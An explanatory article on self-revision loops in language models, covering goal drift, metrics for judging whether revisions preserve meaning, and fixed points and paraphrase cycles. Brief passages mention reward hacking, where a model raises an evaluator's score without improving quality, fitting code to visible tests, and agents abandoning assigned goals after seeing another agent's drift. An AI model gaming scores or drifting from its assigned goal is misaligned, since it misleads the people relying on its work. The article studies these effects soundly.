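# Self-revision loops in language models: does repeated improvement drift from the original goal?

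## What is a self-revision loop, and how can it drift?

In a self-revision loop, a large language model, a program trained to generate text, revises a piece of material and then receives its revision as the input for another round. The material can be an essay, a computer program, a plan or a research idea. People run these loops by hand when they repeatedly type "make it better" into a chatbot. Software runs them automatically when it drafts code, criticises the draft and rewrites it without human input. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that about a tenth of the 159,134 user queries in a collection of real ChatGPT conversations asked for revision.

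Self-revision loops are appealing because a second attempt is often better than the first. But a loop that makes a text smoother can also move it away from what its original author needed. The likelihood of this drift depends a good deal on the loop's design.

### The loop as a formula

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, write the process as

V(t+1) = R(V(t))

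V(t) is the version of the material after t rounds. V(0) is the seed, the material the loop starts from, whether a person or a model wrote it. V(1) is the first revision, and V(2) is the revision of that revision. R is the model together with its instruction and settings, and each round applies R once to the current version. R, including the wording of the instruction, stays the same in every round.

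R is not quite a mathematical function, because models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same V(t) can lead to different V(t+1)s. A setting called temperature controls this randomness. At temperature zero, the model picks the most likely next word each time, so R is close to a true function.

The formula has no term for the original goal, meaning what the seed and the request were meant to achieve, including requirements nobody wrote down. If R receives only V(t) and a fixed instruction, any information about this particular goal must reach the next round through V(t). By the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, V(t+1) then cannot carry more information about the goal than V(t) did. The text does not have to get worse, because a capable model has learned in training what notices or programs generally need. But once a fact specific to this case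 is lost, such as a phone number that drops out in round three, later rounds cannot restore it.

Many loops give R more than this. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider form in which the next draft depends on the task, the current draft, the feedback on that draft, and whatever the system has kept of earlier drafts and feedback. A round may also take place before a model replies, when it drafts and reworks a solution in its reasoning.

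Self-revision differs from training a model on its own output, which changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine all its later answers. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* that a self-revision loop leaves the weights unchanged. Any damage therefore stays in the text and the conversation around it.

### Self-Refine and the critique step

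The common design comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model generates a draft, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it using that feedback. The feedback and rewriting steps repeat until a stopping rule applies, which in the paper's tests was after at most four rounds. In one example, the draft is a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N one by one. The model criticizes this as slow, suggests the formula n(n+1)/2, and uses it in the rewrite. The rewriting prompt contains the original request and every earlier draft with its feedback.

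They tried the method on seven tasks: writing dialogue replies, speeding up code, making code more readable, solving school mathematics problems, reversing the sentiment of a review, inventing acronyms, and writing sentences that contain up to 30 given concepts. With the GPT models of the day, scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average, though mathematics scores barely changed. The gains shrank with each round, falling from 11.3 points to 6.4 and then 3.0 on the concept sentences.

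### Choices that shape the loop

The simplest loop has no critique. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) told models little more than that the idea, code or solution could be better and that they should improve it. How much a critique adds depends on the task. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with generic feedback, ChatGPT's score on sentiment reversal fell from 43.2 to 31.2, and with no feedback it fell to 0. On code optimisation, the score fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 with generic feedback and to 24.8 with none.

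The source of the critique also matters. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, groups revision methods by whether the critique comes from the model itself, external tools, other models, past episodes, or parallel lines of search. When a model critiques its own draft, the critique can share the misconception behind the draft. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a wrong assumption can then survive several rounds while the wording improves. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) go further in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, arguing that revision without new information is closer to generating another answer than to correcting the old one.

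An outside check gives the model information it did not generate, such as a test result, a measurement, a source document or a person's judgement. Lee and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points over five turns without such help, while Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4% when told which checklist items it had missed. But the score came from the same checklist, so the 98.4% mostly measures how well a model makes corrections that someone else has identified.

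**What the prompt includes.** In a memoryless loop, each round's prompt contains only the latest version and a short instruction, not the original request or earlier versions. Javaji and colleagues ran their twelve-turn conversations this way as a stress test. Self-Refine, by contrast, includes the request and the full history in the prompt. The loop of Wu and colleagues falls somewhere between. It drops earlier versions of a scientific abstract, but every round repeats the paper's title and an instruction to preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers. That instruction restates part of the goal, so the loop depends less on the current draft to preserve it.

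Keeping more history can make a revision loop worse. Jiang and colleagues took loops in which a model had begun to repeat its own failed drafts, and deleted the earlier dialogue while keeping the current draft and feedback unchanged. The share that produced something new in the next step rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B, but final success rose by only 10.8 and 5.0 points. The old dialogue was keeping these models stuck, but removing it was often not enough for them to succeed. A model can also pick up another agent's drift from the history. *Inherited Goal Drift*, a 2026 paper on agents in a simulated stock market, found that recent models kept to their assigned goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed.

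A compromise is to keep the task in the prompt and replace the history with a summary of limited length. In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025), Lovish Madaan (not Aman Madaan, of Self-Refine), Didolkar and colleagues have the model write a new summary each round, listing agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. They argue that only telling the model to try again loses useful partial results, while a full transcript grows without limit and ties the model to its earlier attempts.

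**Improving or expanding.** An instruction to "improve" a text leaves open whether to add anything new, while "expand" requires new content, which the model has to invent unless the prompt supplies it. An expanding loop therefore moves away from its seed by design, so a test for drift needs to check whether the additions belong there. Length is a poor measure of how far the text has moved. When Javaji and colleagues asked for more novel ideas, Llama 3.1 8B's final answers were over sixteen times as long as its first, but their meaning had shifted only about half as far as that of Claude Sonnet 4's answers, which grew about fourfold.

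**The evaluator.** The model, person or program that scores or criticises a version can be the writer itself or somebody else. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, tested both arrangements on 116 programming problems, with a single review pass and no chance to run the code:

| Writer | Alone | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by Codex GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
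| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Using a different model as the reviewer helped in one direction and did harm in the other. The stronger writer was also the stronger reviewer, so the table reflects relative ability more than the value of a fresh perspective. It also covers only one pass, which is not yet a loop. When the evaluator gives scores instead of corrections, there is a further risk of in-context reward hacking, where the score rises but real quality does not.

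**Whole rewrites or local edits.** In each round, a model can rewrite the entire text or change only selected parts. Rewriting the entire text risks making any sentence worse. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Agentic Context Engineering*, where a model rewrote its working notes in full at each step. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). One step later they had shrunk to 122 tokens, and accuracy on the tasks had dropped from 66.7 to 57.1, below the 63.7 the model achieved without notes. To prevent this, they have the model write small separate entries, which an ordinary program merges into the existing notes.

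Even so, rewriting does not usually cause collapse, and local edits introduce errors of their own. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) compares methods for changing configuration files. When models rewrote the whole file, a weaker one got 2.4% of the edits right and a stronger one, Sonnet, got 97.6%. When models instead wrote a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, at most 2% worked under strict application. The reliable method was to have the model name the field and its new value, then have a program make the edit. This method suits configuration files because they have named fields, which essays lack.

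### Four outcomes, one notice

A landlord writes this for the stairwell:

> The water will be off on Tuesday from 9 to 12. Questions? Call 555-0142.

The goal is that tenants know when they will have no water and whom to call. Some of the requirements are nowhere in the text: the notice has to be true, plain in tone, and short enough to take in while walking past. Now suppose a model revises it:

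> No water Tuesday, 9 to 12. Please fill a kettle or jug before 9. For help, ring 555-0142.

Most of the wording is different and there is a whole new sentence, yet this version serves the goal at least as well as the seed. Another revision might read:

> The water will be off on Thursday from 9 to 12. Questions? Call 555-0142.

Only one word has changed, but tenants who trust the notice will now expect water on Tuesday and have none. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) likewise score edited recipes by whether the meaning has changed. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while writing 0.2 kg instead or reordering the ingredients does not lower it. *Knowledge Pull Requests for Continual Document Authoring* (2026) measures how much of a document survives word for word, but notes that a good revision may rewrite much of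 it.

People often use "drift" for any of four things that can happen to the notice over many rounds. Each can happen without the others.

*Settling* means that the loop has reached a soft fixed point, where further rounds make only small surface changes. It depends on how much neighbouring versions differ, regardless of how far they are from the seed. If every round returns the landlord's notice with at most a comma moved, the loop has settled without changing the notice's meaning. The abstracts of Wu and colleagues come close to this. All 50 settled within ten rounds, and a second model judged ten of them and found the meaning preserved in every one. But a loop can settle just as firmly on the Thursday notice. Jiang and colleagues gave models complete and correct feedback on texts that had to hit an exact word count, and of the runs that still failed, 55% ended with the same wrong draft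 three times in a row.

*Content drift* is change in what the material says or does, relative to the seed. The line about the kettle is a welcome example. A later round might add that toilets will not refill during those hours, which is also true and useful. Each addition changes the content further without harming the text's quality or purpose.

*Degradation* is a fall in quality or correctness by a standard fixed before the loop began. The timing matters, because someone who picks the standard afterwards can call almost any change an improvement. Say the landlord had set a limit of 30 words, and the model produces this:

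> Please be advised that there will be an interruption to the supply of water on Tuesday, commencing at 9 and concluding at 12, and that any questions arising in connection with this interruption should be directed by telephone to 555-0142.

Every fact is intact and the purpose is still to inform, but few tenants will read to the end. If the next round thoroughly rewords the text at the same length, the loop has not settled either. Javaji and colleagues saw something similar in code. The stronger models passed the most tests on the first turn and often almost none by the fourth, while a measure of meaning changed little. The parallel is imperfect because a program that stops working does something different, so on a strict reading its content has drifted too.

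*Goal drift* is a shift in what the process is in effect working towards. The term comes from research on agents, which are models that act over many steps. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) define it as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. They measure it by comparing the agent's investments with those it makes when nothing pushes it off course, and make no claim about what happens inside the model. In a revision loop, the comparable evidence is what the critiques address and which versions the loop keeps. Suppose the early critiques concern whether tenants will know the hours, but by round five they concern only whether the landlord comes across as considerate. The goal has shifted, even though the latest version may still contain every fact and state it just as clearly. The text may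 drift too in later rounds.

A loop can also introduce an error without any change of goal. For example, it can change Tuesday to Thursday even if every critique focused on clear information. The landlord needs the critiques as well as the finished notice to tell an error from a change of goal, and needs the seed to catch the error at all. A memoryless loop has discarded the seed by the second round.

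## How can one measure whether a revision still serves the original goal?

The landlord can compare two notices by eye, but someone running a loop over hundreds of documents needs a metric. Many existing metrics measure how much the text has changed, which is easier to calculate than whether the change matters.

### Measures of change

The simplest measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Wu and colleagues divide it by the length of the longer text, so that it runs from 0 to 1:

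Δ(t) = EditDistance(V(t), V(t+1)) / max(|V(t)|, |V(t+1)|)

The distance Δ between neighbouring versions can show when a text has settled. One rule says a text has reached a soft fixed point when Δ is below 0.02 and the word count changes by less than 3%, twice in a row. Replacing the earlier version, V(t), with the seed text, V(0), gives the distance from the seed instead.

Changing "9" to "8" in a 200-character text gives a distance of 1/200, or 0.005, which is small enough to count as evidence that the text has settled. But if the text is a notice to tenants about the water, they now have the wrong hour, and the notice fails its purpose. A full paraphrase can score above 0.5 and still serve the tenants well. Wu and colleagues treat the distance only as evidence of stability.

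Embedding distance is an attempt to track meaning. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Javaji and colleagues build two measures on this. If E(t) is the vector for version t, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors (1 when they point the same way), then

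drift from origin(t) = 1 − cos(E(0), E(t))

volatility(t) = 1 − cos(E(t−1), E(t))

Many small revisions in one direction produce a large drift with low volatility, while a text that flips between two phrasings has higher volatility but hardly drifts. Drift also depends on the starting point. Javaji and colleagues measure drift from the model's first answer, so if that answer misread the task, low drift means only that the loop stayed close to the misreading.

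Embeddings handle paraphrase better than edit distance does, but they handle numbers and negation poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on measurements. In the two they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike as strings. One of those two models was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, which Javaji and colleagues used to compute their drift scores. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two sentences about grant funding that differed only in "may" and "may very well" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

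Javaji and colleagues also measure lexical novelty and growth. Lexical novelty is the share of two-word and three-word phrases in a version that appeared in no earlier version. The growth factor is the length of a version divided by the length of the first, in words for prose and in lines for code. A high growth factor can reveal padding, and low novelty can show that a model has begun to repeat itself. Neither measure accounts for what the words mean.

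Here is how four versions of the landlord's notice score against the 14-word seed, ignoring capitals and punctuation when counting phrases:

| Version | Edit distance | New phrases | Growth factor | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "8 to 12" in place of "9 to 12" | 0.014 | 20% | 1.0 | No, wrong hour |
| "Thursday" in place of "Tuesday" | 0.027 | 20% | 1.0 | No, wrong day |
| "Please fill a kettle or jug" | over 0.5 | 91% | 1.3 | Yes |
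| "Please be advised that" | at least 0.7 | 97% | 2.9 | Poorly, few will finish it |

The two versions that mislead tenants have the lowest scores in every column, and no cut-off would fix this. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a two-word edit can change a claim's meaning while a rewritten paragraph can preserve it, so the size of an edit cannot show whether the meaning changed.

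### Checklists and hidden tests

The alternative is to write down what the text has to do before the loop starts, and score every version against that. Lee and colleagues did this for 1,000 problems, with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no items each. If a version meets N_c of its N items, then

Acc = 100 × N_c / N

and a stricter score, Pass, is 1 if the version meets every item and 0 otherwise. They also checked the checklists. They removed any item that the reference answer itself failed, which was 1.1% of them, and asked six experts to review a sample of 854 items. The experts judged 96.1% of these appropriate.

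The landlord's list might have five items: the right day, the right hours, the right phone number, no more than 30 words, and a plain tone. The kettle version meets all five. The Thursday version meets four, for an Acc of 80, and the "Please be advised" version meets three, for an Acc of 60. With equal weights, the Thursday version scores higher even though its wrong day would leave tenants unprepared for the loss of water. Both versions get a Pass score of 0, which is safer but hides the difference between a wrong day and a stiff tone. Giving the day and hours more weight than the tone would rank the "Please be advised" version above the Thursday one.

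*RubricCraft* (2026) describes a way to find faults in a checklist by comparing many attempts at the same task. An item is unfair if attempts that meet the intent of the task still fail it. For example, an item requiring the exact words "Questions? Call" would be unfair to the kettle version, which has "For help, ring". A list is incomplete if attempts differ in some important way that no item covers. The landlord's list has no item on preparing for the outage, so the kettle version gets no credit for its most useful sentence. An item may also fail to discriminate, meaning that every attempt gets the same result on it. *RubricCraft* advises against deleting such items for that reason alone. This is good advice in a loop, because every version may pass "gives the phone number" until a later revision drops the number.

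For code, the natural way to check a revision is to run tests that compare the program's output with the correct output. Javaji and colleagues ran unit tests on every version of every program. The results depend on what the program does, however much its code has changed. Tests don't measure speed, readability or handling of unusual inputs unless someone writes them to do so.

The tests should stay hidden from the model doing the revising, because a model that can see them can write code to fit them. Checklists should stay hidden too. When Lee and colleagues gave models feedback on only half of the checklist items, the models fixed what the feedback covered and struggled with the rest. Scoring only the items covered by the feedback would have made revision look very effective.

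### What an average hides

Suppose a loop revises 100 answers, of which 60 start out right. It repairs 12 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 9 of the 60 right ones. That leaves 51 + 12 = 63 right answers, so accuracy rises by three percentage points. But the loop also breaks 15% of the initially right answers, which the change in accuracy doesn't show.

It is better to report the two rates separately. If A is the starting accuracy, r the share of wrong answers repaired and b the share of right answers broken, then the new accuracy is

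A′ = A(1 − b) + (1 − A)r

In the example, r is 0.30 and b is 0.15. If those rates held for a set of answers that was 90% right at the start, accuracy would fall to 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 79.5%, because the loop would have more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair. One could not predict this ten-point loss from the three-point gain on the first set alone.

Revisions in real loops also both fix and break answers. Lee and colleagues found that between DeepSeek-R1's second and third turns, 19.1% of all answers went from right to wrong and 8.1% went from wrong to right. The share that was correct fell only by the difference, 11 points, from 44.1% to 33.1%.

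Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, apply this idea to long reports. They tested five research agents, which are systems that search the web and write reports with citations. Each report had a weighted checklist, and a model graded each criterion as absent, partly covered or fully covered. The agent then received feedback and revised its report. The *incorporation rate* is the share of requested points that the new version covers fully. The *break rate* is

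(criteria at least partly covered before, whose grade fell) / (criteria at least partly covered before)

When the feedback asked for one missing point, every agent incorporated it at least 90% of the time. But their revisions also failed an average of 31% of the criteria that their previous drafts had met, and four of the five agents lost coverage overall. Checking only whether the agent had made the requested change would not have revealed these losses. Most of these agents ran on models that are now old, so today's rates may be lower.

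The checklist has no penalty for length, and one agent, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, scored well partly because its reports were about twice as long as the others. Relying on a single score is also risky because it can miss what a revision made worse. When Sonar was asked only to reflect on its report and revise it, its presentation score rose by between 2.5 and 6 points on the three sets of questions, but the share of its cited claims that the sources supported fell by 56 to 67 percentage points, and 68% of its revised reports had no citations.

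### Human raters and model judges

In blind human rating, people compare versions without knowing which came first or who wrote them. They can notice things missing from a checklist, such as a tone that would irritate tenants. But a preference for the new version is weak evidence that it still serves the original goal. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that raters tended to prefer texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity and excitement, but disagreed about which texts were more trustworthy or authentic. Most also guessed which text came from a model, though without much confidence, so the blinding was imperfect.

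Revision can make a text clearer while changing its meaning. Models change the meaning significantly even when people ask only for grammar edits, according to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026). If the original notice says that the water goes off at 9, a rater who sees only the revised notice cannot tell whether it gives the right time. Raters therefore need the original facts to judge whether a revision preserves the message, but they should not know which version is which.

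Raters' standards also change over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, with a control idea included in both. The researchers subtracted the change in each person's rating of the control from that person's second-wave ratings of the AI's ideas. In a revision loop, the unchanged seed text can serve as the control. If the ratings of the revision and the seed have both risen by one point since last month, the raters have become more generous and the text has not improved.

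A model judge costs far less than a panel of people and can read every version. It can go wrong by reacting to new wording when the meaning is the same, or by failing to react when the meaning has changed. Chen, Chen and colleagues measured both:

S = P(the verdict stays the same, given a harmless edit)

R = P(the verdict changes, given an edit that changes the correct verdict)

Their judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. An edit to the claim could be harmless, such as reordering the clauses, or harmful, such as changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" or deleting the word "may". Three human annotators independently determined which edits made a claim stronger or broader. Across seven judges, S averaged 94.5% and R only 31.9%. When an edit removed a hedge, the verdict changed just 21% of the time. This is a serious weakness for checking revisions, because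 a model told to make a text clearer or more confident may remove hedges.

A judge that gave every text the same verdict would have an S of 100% and an R of zero, so consistency alone doesn't make a judge trustworthy. The seven judges were mostly small, cheap models. The best, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached an R of 56.1%, and the strongest current models may well do better.

*Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) found many cases of the opposite error, in which a score changes though the meaning has not. The study made 4,044 meaning-preserving rewrites of 674 human peer reviews and scored them on 29 measures that rely on a model judge. Changes in score were widespread, and few of the measures were robust. This is compatible with the high S in the other study, because Chen, Chen and colleagues had set each judge's cut-off so that it held steady on at least 90% of harmless edits. A more sensitive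 cut-off would catch more real changes but also raise more false alarms.

### Generic measures against purpose-built parsers

Laban and colleagues checked several of these measures against a stricter one. In their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, models edit a document and then undo the edit, so the right result is always the original document. For each of 52 kinds of document, they wrote a parser, a program that breaks the document into parts so that another program can compare them with those of the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score, and the tips for 20%.

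An appendix compares the parser-based scores with generic measures on 9,851 results, using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two measures rank everything in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The best generic measure was GPT 5.4 acting as a judge, with a ρ of 0.634. But about half of the results were easy to score because the output was much shorter or longer than the original. On the remaining 4,600 or so, where the lengths were within 20% of each other, the judge's ρ fell to 0.474. Edit distance and word overlap had a ρ of about 0.40. BERTScore, which matches texts token by token using embeddings, had a ρ of only 0.284, probably because it processed just the beginning of most documents.

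Squaring ρ gives the share of the variance that a measure captures. For the judge, this share is about 22% on the hard cases and about 40% on the full sample. The paper's statement that generic measures captured at most 25% is based on this calculation and applies only to the hard cases. Those cases matter more for revision loops, though, because a draft that has lost most of its text is easy to spot without a judge.

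Edit distance and word overlap overestimated drift in documents that had new wording but the same content, while embeddings and model judges underestimated it in documents that looked right but contained serious errors. Underestimating drift is worse for someone trying to catch it, because a missed error goes into the next round, while a false alarm only requires a second look.

The comparison assumes the parser is correct. If the judge notices something the parser misses, the judge is scored as wrong, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their parsers have gaps. These gaps probably don't explain most of the disagreement, because they tested each parser by removing content and checking that the score fell in proportion. A more important limit is that a parser needs a single right result to compare with. They therefore excluded requests such as "make this recipe more appealing", which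 many different recipes would satisfy, and the instruction "improve this" in a revision loop is the same kind of request.

### When nobody stated the whole goal

Every measure that tests for the goal depends on somebody having written the goal down, and people rarely write down all of it. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how often models meet requirements that the prompt leaves out. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated only some of them. In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was highest, at 70.7%, for format requirements, such as opening with a summary. It was 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

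Unstated requirements were also less stable. When a newer version of a model replaced an older one, a drop of more than 20 points was almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. The experiment changed the model and the prompt and did not run a loop, but the results suggest that a loop is likely to do unnoticed harm in the special cases that the author took for granted and that no generic idea of good writing covers.

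A fuller written brief can help a great deal. In tests by Lee and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro met every checklist item on 31.3% of problems after five turns of revising without guidance, and on 75.8% when it could read the criteria. A brief also stays the same across rounds, and someone other than the author can apply it. But Yang and colleagues found that models follow each requirement less reliably as a prompt includes more of them, with a drop of up to 19%. They got better results by leaving out requirements that the model already met. An evaluator can check one item at a time, so the checklist for judging a revision can be longer than the prompt for writing it.

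No brief settles what to do when a revision contains something its author never considered. Suppose the landlord first sees the line about the kettle in round five and likes it. *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 study of people building evaluations, calls it criteria drift when people revise their criteria as they see more outputs. One participant remarked that people "know a bad output when they see it". This is hard to reconcile with the rule that the standard must be fixed before the loop begins. The landlord may have discovered a requirement that was already implied, since the notice was always meant to help tenants cope without water, or may just have liked what was on the page. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed the same behaviour but leaves open how much of it was a real change in criteria and how much was a response to those particular outputs.

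One safeguard is to apply any new criterion to the seed and every earlier version, and to keep reporting scores on the old checklist alongside the new ones. Readers can then see whether round five is better by the original standard or only by a standard introduced because of round five.

The original author has the strongest claim to judge whether a changed goal is an improvement. If a model wrote the original text, the person who requested it has that claim. An independent reader is a poor substitute because the author knows things that the text leaves out, such as when a plumber is due. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the emotions that writers reported with those that other people and models inferred from their texts. Both people and models had significant limits, though models did better in almost every comparison. The parallel is loose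 because emotions differ from purposes, but a text also shows only part of what its author intended.

An independent reader is a good test of whether the text works. The landlord could show the notice to someone from another building for five seconds, then ask when the water will be off and which number to call. Comparing the answers with the brief would catch the Thursday version, and probably the "Please be advised" version. Someone would still have to ask the landlord whether the extra sentence about the kettle is acceptable.

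Even the author's approval may not show that a revision still serves the original goal, because a text can serve people other than its author. A landlord who is tired of phone calls might like a revised notice that leaves out the phone number, but the tenants would have good reason to object.

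## Does the text settle, or does it keep changing?

Some loops settle on a version, while others produce a new one every round. Which happens seems to depend more on the instruction than on the age of the model. This matters because anyone judging a revised notice has to pick a version first, which is easier if the text has settled.

### Fixed points, cycles and attractors

A fixed point is a text that the model returns unchanged, so that V(t+1) = V(t). In a two-step cycle, the model keeps alternating between two texts. For example, one round might change the end of the landlord's notice from "Questions? Call 555-0142" to "For help, ring 555-0142", and the next round might change it back.

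An attractor is a fixed point, a cycle or a larger group of texts that a loop moves towards from many starting points. If someone slightly changes a text in the attractor, the loop returns to the attractor. The starting points that lead to an attractor form its basin of attraction.

At temperature zero, a memoryless loop with a maximum reply length must end in a fixed point or a cycle, because the model can produce only so many different texts and must eventually repeat one. From then on the loop repeats itself, since the same input always gives the same output. This guarantee has little practical value because the first repeat could take trillions of rounds, but real loops often repeat quickly. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of repeated paraphrasing and translation, reports that chains typically reach a fixed point or a short cycle if the model always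 picks the most likely next word. Random word choice removes the guarantee, because the model can then change a text that it returned unchanged the round before.

### Abstracts that stop changing

Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) for ten rounds each. They told the model to preserve the content, make only genuine improvements, leave already optimal sentences alone, and avoid needless paraphrasing.

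They ran the loop at two temperatures, the default and zero, with the model's explicit reasoning switched off. They counted exact fixed points, where an abstract came back unchanged, and soft ones, using the 0.02 edit-distance threshold described earlier.

| | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Reached a soft fixed point | 100% | 100% |
| Average time to reach it | 2.42 rounds | 1.38 rounds |
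| Reached an exact fixed point | 94% | 100% |
| Average time to reach it | 4.66 rounds | 2.60 rounds |
| Unchanged in the tenth round | 56% | 92% |

The last row shows that a text can stop changing and later start again. At the default temperature, 47 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged at least once, but only 28 came back unchanged in the tenth round. The other 19 had started changing again, though the average edit in that round was only 0.0055. Four abstracts also started changing again at temperature zero. A deterministic function would always return the same output for the same text, so the model's output must vary slightly even at that setting.

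Recent abstracts might settle quickly because their authors had already polished them with a language model, so Wu and colleagues also tested 15 abstracts from ICML 2020 at temperature zero. All 15 reached an exact fixed point, though they changed a little more than the recent ones in the first round (0.076 against 0.059) and took slightly longer to settle (3.0 rounds against 2.6).

At the default temperature, the average change per round falls steeply and then flattens out, close to this curve:

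Δ(t) ≈ 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

With the first revision at t = 0, the curve gives changes of about 0.066, 0.030, 0.016 and 0.011 for the first four revisions, so the change drops below the 0.02 threshold at the third. The part of the change above 0.0070 shrinks by about 60% each round, since exp(−0.923) is about 0.40. The curve levels off at 0.0070, which in an abstract of 1,500 characters is about ten characters per round, enough for a hyphen and a changed word.

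The curve fits the averages closely, with an R² of 0.990 (1 would be a perfect fit). But it has three adjustable parameters and only ten averages to match, and a single abstract may change less smoothly than the averages do.

The curve suggests ending the loop once the change has stayed below a small threshold for two rounds in a row. The change is below 0.02 in both the third and fourth revisions, so the loop would stop after four rounds instead of ten. This rule takes little compute to apply because a short program can calculate the edit distance without a judge.

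The rule can also stop a loop while the text is still drifting. A text that changes by 1% per round in the same direction meets the rule from the start, yet it could differ from the seed by 30% after 30 rounds. Measuring the distance from the seed as well would reveal this. The ICML abstracts probably did not drift this way. Adding up the curve over all ten rounds gives about 0.17, which is roughly the furthest an average abstract can have moved.

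### Paraphrases that go back and forth

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to paraphrase 1,000 English sentences, then to paraphrase the paraphrases, for 15 rounds. Although a sentence has a great many possible paraphrases, each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier.

In one example, GPT-4o-mini repeatedly reworded a sentence about the filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority of US senators block a vote. In round 7, the filibuster "serves as a safeguard" against 51 senators "dominating the minority". In round 8, it "acts as a protection" against their "overpowering the minority". Round 9 returns to both phrases from round 7 but adds "simple" before "majority", so the cycle is not exact.

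To measure this, Wang and colleagues define a periodicity score:

τ = 1 − the average of d(T(i), T(i−2))

T(i) is the version after i rounds, d is the normalised edit distance, and the average covers the third round through the last. τ is 1 if every version exactly matches the one two rounds before it. On English sentences, six of the eight models had τ values between 0.60 (Llama 3 70B) and 0.86 (Qwen2.5 7B), with GPT-4o at 0.81. All eight models date from 2024 and are well behind current ones.

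A high τ does not prove that a text is cycling. A text that never changes also matches the version from two rounds earlier, so it too scores 1. To tell a cycle from a fixed point, one also needs the distance between neighbouring versions:

| Pattern | Distance from previous version | Distance from two versions back | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-step cycle | Large | 0 | 1 |
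| Slow change in one direction | Small | Small | Near 1 |
| Extensive new changes every round | Large | Large | Low |

Wang and colleagues compared every version with every other one and found that the odd rounds resemble each other, as do the even rounds, so the paraphrases go back and forth. The stopping rule based on small edits would never end such a loop, because consecutive versions remain very different. A program can detect the cycle by also comparing each version with the one two rounds earlier, or it can limit the number of rounds.

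The researchers then tried to break the cycle. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made the versions differ more, but the two-step pattern persisted, and higher temperatures produced nonsense. The pattern also continued when they switched between four models or picked one of four prompts at random each round. The prompts were a weak test because they only asked the model to "paraphrase", "rephrase", "rewrite" or "polish" the text. A longer prompt that required varied vocabulary and sentence structure had a larger effect, lowering τ from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33, about half the 0.68 the researchers report for a direct paraphrase.

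They also edited 5% of the text after each round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered τ only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. This is better evidence of an attractor than repetition alone, because the loop kept returning to similar wording after these edits.

Part of the effect may come from how the paraphrases were selected. In each round the model produced ten candidates, and the researchers fed the most probable one into the next round, which favours the model's habitual phrasings. When they picked a candidate at random instead, the cycle weakened with little loss of meaning. Picking the least probable candidate also weakened the cycle but preserved the meaning less well.

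### Why did the abstracts stop when the paraphrases did not?

The two studies differ in their instructions, their tasks and their models, and any of these could explain the results.

A model that follows an instruction to paraphrase cannot return the same text, so it never reaches a fixed point, but it can easily enter a cycle. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is also a good paraphrase of B, and a model that strongly favours certain wordings will often go back to A. Wang and colleagues tested this by showing the model the previous version as well as the current one and requiring the new text to differ from both. The two-step cycle became a three-step cycle, as expected if the model returns to a wording it favours as soon as the instructions allow.

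The ICML prompt, by contrast, tells the model to leave good sentences alone. Each study therefore partly measured how well models follow instructions. If a model stops editing when told to avoid needless edits, that is not strong evidence that the text would settle without that instruction.

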